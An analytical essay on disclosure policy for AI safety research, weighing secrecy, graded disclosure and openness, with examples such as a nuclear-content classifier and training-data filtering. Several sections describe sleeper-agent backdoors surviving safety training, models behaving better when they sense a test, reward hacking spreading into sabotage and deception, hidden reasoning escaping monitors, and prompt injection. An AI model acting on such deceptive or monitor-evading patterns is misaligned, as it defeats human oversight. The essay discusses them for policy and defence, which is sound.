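The AI Futures Project also argues that openness would weaken the incentive to race. Companies now have a reason to develop models whose reasoning humans can't read, because a rival might do it first and gain an advantage. If competitors could immediately copy the technique for building them, a company would gain little by giving up the ability to monitor its model.

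The group admits that openness would help secret projects elsewhere. It guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under the arrangement that redacts reports but lets researchers come and go, and 14% if researchers could neither leave the site nor send information out. Its members say they are not security experts and call the figures very rough.

### Sharing alignment methods with rivals

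Aschenbrenner wants to keep training methods from China so that the United States has time to make its own AI safe. Some defenders of openness would exempt alignment methods from this secrecy. If a Chinese lab lost control of a very powerful system, the harm might spread beyond China. If the lab is going to build the system anyway, Americans are safer when the lab has the best available means of controlling it.

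Scientists from both countries endorsed part of this reasoning at a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, which had more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting research priorities. It identifies "areas of mutual interest", where developers would benefit from sharing results even with competitors, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Examples include risk thresholds, some ways of verifying what others are doing, risk-management standards and some risk evaluations. A country that discovers that a new system could help criminals worldwide may also want to tell other countries, so that they can reduce the risk.

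Song and colleagues also warn that techniques that bring out further dangerous abilities, as opposed to tests that only measure them, may be too sensitive to share. A lab might therefore tell a rival that a model can help with a cyberattack but withhold the instructions and software that brought out its full ability.

Most of these examples concern measuring and managing risk. Sharing techniques for training a model to do what its developers intend needs further argument, because they might also make a rival's models more useful to an army or a secret police. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines how joint safety research could advance a rival's capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm, and how the danger varies with the area of research. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons,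 for example, involve national security information that could leak to the rival.

The case for sharing alignment methods depends on whether powerful AI that nobody controls seems worse than powerful AI that obeys a rival government. Someone who mainly fears loss of control should want good alignment methods to spread widely, while someone who mainly fears the Chinese government has less reason to help it build reliable systems, especially if better control would encourage it to move faster. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* avoids part of this dilemma by assuming a deal in which both governments limit AI development and inspect each other's data centers. Without such a deal, the US would be opening its research to a rival that might not reciprocate. The METR evaluator, who likes the plan, concedes that it would require the US to give up "a huge chunk" of its lead.

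### What defenders of openness would still withhold

None of these authors wants to publish everything. Kokotajlo and Ball would let a company conceal how it achieved a new capability and redact sensitive parts of its safety case. A company that reported through the government's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) could also remain anonymous. Klyman and colleagues would protect only researchers who follow strict good-faith rules.

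The AI Futures Project would keep secret the model weights, some training data and settings, and the internal activity of running models. Under its plan, no one could view this material directly, not even the researchers working on the model. Data leaving the research centers would be limited to about one megabyte per second, making it harder to smuggle out the weights.

The Corson panel wanted strict classification for the properties of actual weapons that would help an enemy develop countermeasures. Knowing about an unpatched software flaw helps an attacker at least as much. But the maintainers of widely used software can't fix a flaw in secret the way a military can fix a weapon's weakness.

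## The case for graded and delayed disclosure

Maintainers of public software can't repair a flaw in complete secrecy, but they can often repair it before most attackers hear about it. The software industry's routine for doing this is called coordinated disclosure. People who want neither classification nor full openness for AI findings usually start from that routine. They favor graded disclosure, in which different audiences get different parts of a finding at different times, according to the risk.

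### Coordinated disclosure in software

Security researchers call an unknown flaw a "zero-day", because defenders have had zero days to prepare for it. The person who finds the flaw first reports it privately to the program's maintainers, with enough detail to reproduce it, and sets a deadline, commonly 90 days. The maintainers confirm the flaw, write a patch and release it. The finder then waits a few more weeks before publishing the details, because users need time to install the patch and attackers can work out the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. If the maintainers do nothing, the finder publishes when the deadline passes.

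Security researchers often publish a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real, but withhold the fully working attack, according to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018).

The deadline gives the maintainers a reason to hurry and keeps a company from hiding an embarrassing flaw. It also ends the secrecy without anyone's permission. But it works only if the maintainers can keep up, and AI has made this much harder. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that its Glasswing partners had uncovered many flaws but that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company now offers open-source projects free regular scans and proposes patches along with the flaws it reports. A 90-day deadline puts useful pressure on a volunteer who has one flaw to fix, but when dozens are due at once, publishing on schedule may mostly help attackers.

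### How the idea came to AI

Brundage and colleagues brought this practice into the debate about AI with a report that grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford. Its 26 authors included staff of OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Machine learning researchers at the time put most of their work online, often with the code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should withhold some findings for security reasons, or "merely delay" them.

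Brundage and colleagues listed arrangements to study rather than proposing a rule. These included assessing risks before publication and sharing some results only with organizations that met standards of security and ethics. Another was to let customers use a model without seeing its technical details, which is how the leading American companies now sell their best models. They pointed out that researchers already chose among many degrees of openness, from describing a rough idea to releasing a trained model with code and tips for running it. Some published an algorithm without the settings that made it work well.

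They also saw that a company could abuse the idea by citing the risk of misuse to protect an advantage over competitors, so they asked anyone who withheld a finding to publicly give their reasons. They left open the difficult question of what the equivalent of a patch is for an AI system.

### The zoning taxonomy

Pistillo and Stix make the audience for a finding depend on how close a model has come to causing serious harm. They adapted the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers trace the chain of events that could lead to an accident. They give the example of a bank robber who can't break into a vault without knowing how to pick locks, and can't pick locks without good hand-eye coordination. Someone watching for these skills would have a warning long before the robbery.

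For scheming, the early zones cover abilities such as a model's reasoning about itself. In the middle zones, a model can work out that it is less likely to achieve its goals if people discover them. Close to the red line, it can lie about its goals and abilities even under strong oversight. Government AI safety institutes would receive warnings about these abilities and guard the later warnings more closely. At the most sensitive stage, they might deal only with company employees who held security clearances.

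Pistillo and Stix chose these institutes because they don't compete with AI companies and mostly lack regulatory powers, so a company has less to fear from telling them. Pistillo and Stix want secrecy because a finding could help others develop the same ability, and because news of one company's progress could push its rivals to cut corners on safety. The institutes would also warn their counterparts abroad, for example with a "tearline", a passage that gives the substance of a secret report without its sensitive sources or methods. Pistillo and Stix deliberately leave aside what the public should learn.

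### The disclosure ladder

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, starts from the public record. Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, wants outsiders to be able to check a safety claim without acquiring the dangerous capability it concerns. He compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to synthesize the drug. His ladder has four levels:

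- **L0, public:** researchers release the code, the data where the law allows, the tests and the overall results.
- **L1, public with redactions:** they remove prompts, model weights or attack details that would convey the capability, and record why.
- **L2, controlled access:** vetted outsiders receive the sensitive material so that they can repeat the work or try to break it.
- **L3, delayed release:** researchers announce at once that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk falls or a safeguard exists.

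The outside checking would be new for much of the field. Navaie found that none of the ten alignment papers in a pilot sample cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and he coded it alone, but the result suggests that a journal adopting the ladder would first have to find people willing to do the checking.

### One finding under both schemes

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model on a simulated waterworks. In January the model finds weaknesses in a common pump controller's software. In April, with a particular prompt and set of tools, it writes an attack that stops the simulated pump. Governments and companies have agreed that the red line is a model shutting down a whole plant without human help. In June the company publishes a paper on the April result, using the ladder.

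| Who learns | Under the zoning taxonomy | Under the disclosure ladder |
|---|---|---|
| The national AI safety institute | The weak points in January and the attack in April | The redacted paper in June, or more if the company chooses it as a vetted tester |
| Institutes abroad | An alert in January if their security is good enough, and perhaps only a tearline in April | The redacted paper in June |
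| Academics | Nothing by right | The test design and success rate in June; a vetted few also get the prompt and tools |
| The controller's manufacturer and water utilities | Nothing by right | In June, that the attack is possible; the withheld details after a fix |

Under the zoning taxonomy, the government gets the news five months sooner. Under the ladder, far more people get it, but only once the company makes a research claim, which it may never do. A government could adopt both, but neither would require anyone to call the manufacturer in January, the first step in coordinated disclosure, so the company would have to add that call itself. Navaie's vetted outsiders would check whether a claim is true, but they may have no way to repair a pump controller.

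### The nuclear-content classifier

Officials can also rewrite secret knowledge so that civilians can use it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, did this for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts began testing in April 2024 whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

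After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's team could see. The team used it to build a classifier to detect signs of weapons development.

The two sides then had trouble testing the classifier together, because the NNSA couldn't share certain classified information and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. They instead used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples the NNSA had supplied and ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the results. Anthropic then made corrections and repeated the process.

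Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025 (Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025)). In the preliminary test, it caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These percentages imply that roughly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 50 could easily label all 80 correctly.

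The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real Claude conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

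Anthropic published these figures without the list of signs or an account of what the NNSA's testers got out of Claude. This makes it hard to answer Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety. She calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" because a model that wasn't trained on nuclear secrets has none to reveal. Such a model might still help a weapons builder by assembling scattered public facts, but outsiders would need the test results to know whether Claude could.

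The classifier at least shows that engineers without clearances can sometimes use secret expertise without seeing all of it. This was easier because a filter only has to recognize a dangerous conversation, whereas a programmer repairing a flaw would need more than a list of warning signs. It also helped that the direct beneficiaries were few and easy to reach. They were Anthropic and the other leading AI companies to which it offered the approach through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

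### Who decides, who is told and for how long

Someone has to decide which part of a finding goes to whom. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) criticizes the AI company Conjecture's policy, published in 2022, for letting an appointed coordinator decide how secret information should be without concrete criteria or accountability for mistakes.

Navaie would give the decision to a committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. The committee would have to state who could misuse the material, how much harm was plausible, whether redaction or limited access could reduce it, which level of the ladder applied, and when someone would reconsider the decision. A missing answer would count against the restriction. The members would sign a public log, and any appeal would go to a new committee on which at least half the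 members had not handled the case before.

This is clearly better than a lone coordinator, though the lead researcher may work for a company that would prefer not to disclose. For less consequential claims about proprietary work, a company could also use its own safety team instead of the outside expert. Navaie calls the scheme a proposal that still needs a trial.

Choosing insiders fairly is harder. Brundage and colleagues suggested reasonable standards, good information security and ethical conduct, but a large company can document these much more easily than a volunteer can. Navaie would let people challenge a restriction or the makeup of the committee, but does not list exclusion from the vetted group as grounds for appeal. Choosing the "trusted partners" under Executive Order 14409 raises the same problem.

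Insiders can also lose access for reasons unrelated to the danger. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported one such case in June. Those parts of the NSA lost access to a model rather than a research finding, but if a dispute can cut them off, a small hospital should be wary of relying on a private arrangement for its warnings.

Temporary secrecy could also become permanent. Someone who finds a software vulnerability can publish it when the deadline passes, whether or not the maintainer agrees. On Navaie's ladder, the date only obliges the committee to reconsider the restriction, which it may keep. Pistillo and Stix explain how to tighten protection as a model approaches a red line but set no date for loosening it. Navaie's public log helps, because a hospital's security chief could at least learn that someone was withholding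 a relevant finding and ask for it. A stronger rule would release the material automatically unless the committee signed a new justification.

### Findings with no fix

A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a new jailbreak by changing the safeguards for everyone, but no company can do that for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Kembery doubts that anyone could govern leaks of jailbreaks well, but still thinks they are worth slowing. If each person who hears a secret tells five others, the fifth round of telling reaches 3,125 people, compared with one person if each tells only one other. A delay of a few days may be enough to protect systems that are awaiting a patch.

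A delay of a few days would do little against a recipe for a pathogen that has no vaccine. Under Navaie's L3, researchers would withhold the recipe until the risk fell or a countermeasure existed, which might take decades. For this kind of finding, graded disclosure comes close to the secrecy its supporters wanted to avoid. Unlike under ordinary classification, though, the public would know that a restriction existed and who had approved it, and health officials could learn the type of agent.

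Kembery would sometimes intervene earlier, by not funding research likely to produce such a finding. That avoids the question of whom to tell, but if someone hostile makes the discovery anyway, vaccine developers will have no warning.

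## Whether alignment and interpretability methods help attackers

A recipe for a pathogen is plainly dangerous to publish. Alignment research is harder to judge, because it produces ways of controlling and understanding models. People who call it "dual-use" may have any of three harms in mind:

- It may speed up capabilities. A method meant to make models safer can also make them cleverer, cheaper or easier to sell, so rival labs build dangerous systems sooner.
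- It may make a model obey any master. A technique that keeps a model faithful to a hospital's instructions could keep another faithful to a secret police force.
- It may reveal how safeguards fail. Someone who knows what a safeguard looks for has a better chance of getting past it.

Faster progress mainly helps AI developers, including those of a rival state. Making models more obedient helps anyone who already has one and wants to misuse it. Of the three, only knowledge of how safeguards fail directly helps someone attack a system that civilian defenders are running today.

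### The nondisclosure policies of MIRI and Conjecture

Alignment researchers have worried mostly about speeding up capabilities, and two organizations voluntarily restricted their own research for that reason. *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

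MIRI explained its worry by comparing two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic bounds the rounding errors in a calculation. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if alignment theory turned out to be like that, MIRI thought it should publish as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered the neural networks that can. MIRI didn't think it could predict which its own ideas would resemble. It had also noticed that its researchers thought more freely in closed sessions, where they didn't have to vet each idea before saying it.

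MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who were studying the same problems. It also conceded that secrecy matters less if advanced AI is close, because a theoretical insight then has little time to change how people build it. This concession matters more now than it did in 2018, since a theory that needs five or ten years to affect the design of AI may now come too late.

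Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which Kembery criticized for giving one coordinator too much discretion, sorts the company's projects into secret, private and public. It covers only information that could speed up AGI, such as code that trains networks faster, or even the fact that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for doing so. A new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts out secret.

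Conjecture also calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is about 21% (0.95 to the 30th power). By the same arithmetic, a national project with 1,000 staff would have only a 37% chance of keeping all its secrets even if each person were 99.9% reliable. The policy was meant to prevent accidental leaks, and Conjecture left protection against spies to later policies.

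Neither policy does much to support classification. Both organizations could share a secret with any outsider they trusted, with or without a security clearance, and both were trying to avoid helping AI companies in general, not to keep anything from people who attack hospitals.

### Training from human feedback or written principles

Developers make most chatbots follow instructions by training them on human preferences. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. When a developer uses written principles, a model does much of the comparing by checking answers against them. This training can teach a model whatever behavior the judges or principles favor, whether that is refusing to help with weapons or praising a dictator.

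Paul Christiano, who worked on feedback training at OpenAI from 2017, defended that work after ChatGPT's success. He made what he called a wild guess that his involvement had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that others would have adopted feedback training anyway. He also thought researchers needed to fix the obvious failures before they could productively study the subtler ones.

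A critic replied that feedback training was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a model already more than two years old. The critic estimated that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano thought ChatGPT caused a sensation mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't realized how good language models already were.

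They were arguing about how much one research program had mattered, which is nearly impossible to measure. For a decision about secrecy today, the method's availability matters more. The general method has been public for years and developers in China use it too, so classifying it now would achieve nothing. Secrecy could still protect a lab's unpublished refinements, but the lab can keep those as training secrets without classification.

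The worry that alignment research will help governments build obedient models is harder to dismiss. A government that wants a loyal model can already write its own principles and train on them, but the result may be unreliable. Better alignment methods would help both that government and a hospital train more reliable models.

### What the military needs from alignment research

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why armed forces would want such methods. Until recently, AI was often not capable enough for serious military work. As it improves, the main limit on its use will be whether commanders can trust it. Making a model more capable doesn't correct a wrong goal, since a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets may only get better at finding them.

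Civilian developers try to make models helpful, honest and harmless. CNAS points out that an army sometimes needs models that do the opposite by withholding information from users without clearances, deceiving an enemy and supporting the use of force. These models must do so only with proper authorization and must not carry the behavior into other work. Training them is harder than training models for ordinary customers.

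CNAS expects that the country whose forces can trust their AI will have the advantage over its rivals. If CNAS is right, this is probably the best argument for keeping alignment methods secret. China's armed forces are trying to build language models into their command and intelligence systems, and an American paper on making models reliable could help them do it.

Yet CNAS calls for more research by more organizations. It wants the National Science Foundation and the defense and intelligence research agencies to fund basic research on alignment, because competing companies will probably do too little of it. It wants the government to use its purchasing power to support independent evaluators, since no single organization will catch every problem. It also wants the government to give AI experts security clearances in advance and process clearances faster, so it evidently expects some of the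 work to be secret.

It would be reasonable to classify the military uses of a method but not the general method itself. An enemy would learn what to exploit from the rules on when a model may deceive someone, or from the test results of a system in service. Civilian developers also need the training method behind them. The Defense Department would also be an odd choice as the sole custodian of alignment research, since its January 2026 AI strategy ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment".

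### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers look inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool for this, the J++ lens. It estimates how activity in a model's middle layers affects the model's output, then uses the estimate to translate that activity into words. A researcher can sometimes see a step in the model's reasoning that the model never wrote down. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code and a public demonstration that uses Qwen, a Chinese model.

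Defenders can use such methods to check whether a test result can be trusted. In some tests for misaligned behavior, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. CNAS reports that the model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness. Testers who had seen only the model's answers would have thought it safer than it was.

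The argument about publishing this work became prominent in 2023. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) thought that research into a network's detailed mechanisms could speed up capabilities progress by improving a model directly, giving someone an idea for a better design, or helping engineers find faults faster. They recommended showing the riskier work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They considered fundamental insights riskier than tools for detecting something in a model. They also suspected that a few findings would do most of the good or harm, so researchers shouldn't assume that a new paper is harmless because their earlier ones were.

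*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a real case: H3, a language model design from December 2022. H3's inventors took inspiration from Anthropic's research on how models learn from the text in their prompts. The computing needed to relate the words of a text to one another grows with n² in the usual design and with n log n in H3, where n is the text's length. If a text grows from 1,000 words to 10,000, that computing rises 100-fold in the usual design and about 13-fold in H3.

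A commenter on the post replied that they knew of no capability advance credited to interpretability that had lasted as models grew. The comment was made early, and other evidence suggests the opposite. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, credits long study of attention, the mechanism H3 was meant to replace, with "numerous fundamental improvements" to models. Much of that study was informal analysis by people trying to improve models, so classifying safety teams' papers would not have covered it.

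Hobbhahn and Chan also collected other researchers' opinions. Nate Soares of MIRI wanted a large community whose members would share interpretability research freely with each other, keep it from everyone else, and promise not to use it to advance capabilities. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wanted a large, open field and thought most work that would be directly harmful to publish wasn't worth doing. In the comments, one reader quoted the writer 1a3orn, who compared interpretability tools to ordinary software, which improves because thousands of people use it and complain about it. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

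This is the better argument for tools, but it is less convincing for a single insight that would make training far cheaper. Nobody in the debate could show that such an insight was coming or that they would recognize it before publishing.

The leading teams have since moved away from the research that caused most of the concern. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favors work likely to help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Another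 reason is the need to find out why models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real people and systems.

This change probably makes interpretability less likely to speed up capabilities, but it makes the exposure of safeguards a larger concern, because a company may not want to reveal exactly what its monitor looks for. Hobbhahn and Chan had raised the related worry that developers might train models to pass a published test for deception without making them honest, and suggested keeping some tests in reserve. That is a good reason to hide particular test questions for a while, but not to hide how the tools work. A person with only a chat window can't see a model's internal activity anyway, and a rival state can already use the J++ lens on its own models. Whether hidden safeguards hold up better than publicly tested ones is a separate question.

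### Deliberately misaligned test models

Researchers sometimes build a model with hidden harmful behavior to find out whether their tests would catch one. Anthropic's "sleeper agents" behave normally until a trigger appears, then do something harmful. According to CNAS, these models passed standard safety evaluations and kept the hidden behavior through later safety training. Buyers can learn from this that a clean test result isn't enough and that it's worth asking how the developer trained a model. Researchers can also use the models to check whether an interpretability tool finds a known flaw.

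A disloyal employee, a supplier of training data or an intelligence service might want to plant a trigger in someone else's model, and each would learn from the same result that the trigger could survive safety training. Having the training data and settings as well would save an attacker some work. But an intelligence service with its own AI researchers could repeat the experiment without them, since any laboratory that can train a good model can also train a bad one. Withholding those details would therefore mostly slow down smaller groups. If the result itself were withheld, hospitals and many government buyers would keep trusting tests that they shouldn't.

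In other experiments, models learn bad behavior that nobody specifically taught them. Models that learn to cheat on training tasks can become more likely to sabotage and deceive in other situations. CNAS describes a surprising remedy from Anthropic's research, which is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Training then doesn't teach the model that it is breaking the rules, and the bad behavior spreads less. Developers can address the cheating itself with later instructions.

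A developer without a security clearance who never heard of this would very likely do the opposite. Similarly, a developer who punishes a model for writing down a plan to deceive may only teach it to stop writing such plans down. Government buyers could encourage this mistake by rejecting models whose written reasoning looks bad. Keeping findings like these secret would harm the government's own suppliers and deny attackers almost nothing useful.

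### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Most safeguards are meant to stop a model from using information it learned in training. A developer can also keep information out of the model by filtering its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this filtering on biology that might be relevant to weapons. The researchers came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

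They first used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 biology documents. A program then searched the training text and flagged every document containing at least two of these terms. In one version, the team removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. In another, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. This cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

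The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, it used harmless questions about related biology. The original multiple-choice test could easily be gamed by always choosing the longest of the four answers, which scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a harder format in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

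On the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their performance on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the missing material back by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the older safeguards. But the strongest attack defeated every safeguard they tested, alone or in combination.

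These results are encouraging for open models, which a developer can't correct after release, but they are limited. The models were small, the questions measured factual knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon, and each attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. A rival state could use far more computing power, but it could also train its own unfiltered model, so filtering wouldn't stop it anyway. Filtering might stop people who have to use a model that somebody else built.

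Publishing a method for removing knowledge from a model tells attackers little beyond the fact that the model lacks that knowledge, which they would soon notice. The exact list of removed topics might show a would-be attacker which papers matter, so a developer who built such a list with help from weapons experts should keep it private. The National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic did something similar when they published their classifier's accuracy but withheld the indicators it uses.

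Companies are already more secretive than this would require. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result, so other developers couldn't learn from them. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code, and also reported a failure. Training the models on false biology worked no better than filtering alone, and often left them scoring higher on the biology test.

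Filtering could also make access easier to control. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a library of sensitive biology only when a vetted scientist is using it. Vaccine researchers would then get the help they need, and the company wouldn't have to trust every customer.

### Drawing out hidden abilities

A model may fail a dangerous task because it can't do it, because nobody has asked in the right way, or because it is holding back. Evaluators try to distinguish these causes by changing the instructions, giving the model examples and software tools, allowing more attempts, or training it further on the task. AI developers and government testers need these methods to decide whether a model is safe to release. CNAS notes that one evaluator may draw out dangerous behavior that another misses in the same model, so a single test that finds none can be badly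 misleading.

This work, unlike the rest, can produce the means of attack. Instructions and tools that get a model to complete a cyberattack in a test may also work for a criminal, which supports the Singapore Consensus's caution about sharing such techniques with rivals.

General advice, such as giving a model tools or letting it try repeatedly, is too widely known to hide. Secrecy should instead protect the working package for a particular dangerous task. A company may be able to block the package on its own servers and then publish a description, but evaluators may have to withhold a package for an open model much longer. A rival state with skilled evaluators could probably still make its own. Secrecy would therefore mainly slow criminals and terrorists, and only if the package took real expertise to assemble.

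Other developers have a strong claim to see it so that they can test their own models, and many of their staff have no security clearance. Sharing it privately among developers and government testers would serve them better than classifying it, provided that everyone else learns what the model could do.

### Ranking the methods

The case for secrecy is strongest for information that would help attackers, would be hard for them to find on their own, and isn't essential to most defenders. By that standard, none of the methods here should be kept entirely secret, but some of their details should be. The table is ordered from the strongest case for secrecy to the weakest.

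| Method | Most serious harm from publication | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out hidden abilities | Gives an attacker a working tool | Complete instructions and software for a dangerous task, at least until a fix exists |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | Helps someone plant a hidden trigger | Training recipes that make triggers unusually hard to find or remove |
| Interpretability | Might make powerful models cheaper to build; might expose a monitor | Test questions held in reserve, and any rare insight that greatly cuts the cost of training |
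| Training from feedback or principles | Makes a rival's models more reliable | Military rules and the test results of systems in service |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from training data | Points to the most sensitive topics | Expert-made lists of what to remove |

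## Whether AI safeguards are stronger hidden or openly tested

Cryptographers have argued about hidden defenses for much longer than AI developers have. In 1883, when armies wanted codes they could use over the telegraph, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a two-part article on military ciphers that listed six requirements for a good cipher. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its method, so that an enemy who steals the method gains nothing. Only the key, a short piece of information that the sender and recipient share, has to stay secret, and Kerckhoffs wanted it to be easy to change.

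Kerckhoffs wanted designers to assume that the enemy already had their ciphers, but he did not say that armies should publish them. Modern cryptographers usually do, because a cipher that has survived years of attack by strangers deserves more trust than one that only its inventors have examined. An AI company could follow Kerckhoffs's advice and design its safeguards as if attackers knew how they worked, without publishing the design or inviting the public to attack it.

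### What could serve as the key

The closest equivalents to a cryptographic key in an AI safeguard are the weights of the classifiers that check each exchange and the threshold, which is the score at which a classifier blocks a request. A company can keep both secret while explaining how it built the classifiers, so someone who reads the explanation still can't run their own copy to practice an attack.

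But these secrets protect much less than a key does. Without the key to a good cipher, an attacker has to try one key after another, and the designer can make the number of possible keys too large for any computer to search. A person can get past a classifier with any wording that works, without discovering its weights or threshold, and nobody can calculate how many such wordings exist.

A key is also easy to replace, and a thief who has the old key learns nothing about the new one. A developer can change a threshold just as easily, but a stricter threshold blocks more harmless requests and leaves the model's learned weaknesses in place. To remove a weakness, the developer has to train against it, which can have side effects, as it did with Fable 5's new classifier.

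Some weaknesses appear in many models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found attack strategies that worked in 21 of 41 test scenarios and on several families of models. They suspect the cause is a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. If they are right, a company can't avoid the problem by retraining one model or buying a competitor's.

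Finally, each user of a cipher has a different key. As Swire (2001) points out in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, someone who steals Bob's key has to start again to read Alice's messages. A chatbot's classifier usually works the same way for every customer, so one successful attack may work for everyone who hears of it. Swire suggested shipping ordinary software in "five or fifty or five million separate versions" to slow such attacks. An AI company could likewise vary its classifiers from user to user. But it would have to test every version, and an attack that works on different companies' models would probably also work on different versions of one company's classifier.

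### Swire's model of when hiding helps

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, wanted to reconcile the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the American slogan from the Second World War that loose lips sink ships. His 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes, compares how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders.

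Secrecy makes sense in a typical military case because the enemy would learn something new from disclosure, and commanders can tell their own troops without telling anyone else. With widely used software, attackers can often find out how a defense works anyway, while many strangers need to improve or install it, so openness makes sense. Sometimes disclosure would help both attackers and defenders a great deal, as with a serious jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Comparing the help to each side isn't enough to decide what to do in such a case.

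Swire judges the value of secrecy by asking whether an attacker gets one try or many, how much each try reveals, and whether attackers can tell one another what they learned. His example is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall will walk around it. A trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times, however, without learning that it is there.

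| System | Number of tries | What a try reveals | What attackers can share | Value of hiding the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Many, until the company bans the account | Whether the request got through | Wordings that work for other users | Small and usually brief |
| Open-weight model | Unlimited, on the attacker's own computer | The answer and all the model's internal activity | Attacks that work on every identical copy | Almost none |
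| Internal monitor | Many, but the attacker may not know it is there | Little, unless the company visibly reacts | Mostly guesses | Often large |

The distinction between a chatbot and an open-weight model comes from an early objection to Swire. In the mailing-list post *Re: Security & Obscurity*, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) complained that Swire used "attack" both for studying a program on your own computer, where you can reset it as often as you like, and for breaking into a network that somebody else runs and watches. People who download an open model can do the first, but people who use a chatbot are closer to the second, and the company can see what they are trying. Aitel thought the whole analogy with physical security was worthless, but it at least helps explain why a safeguard can be worth hiding on a company's servers and not in a model that anyone can download.

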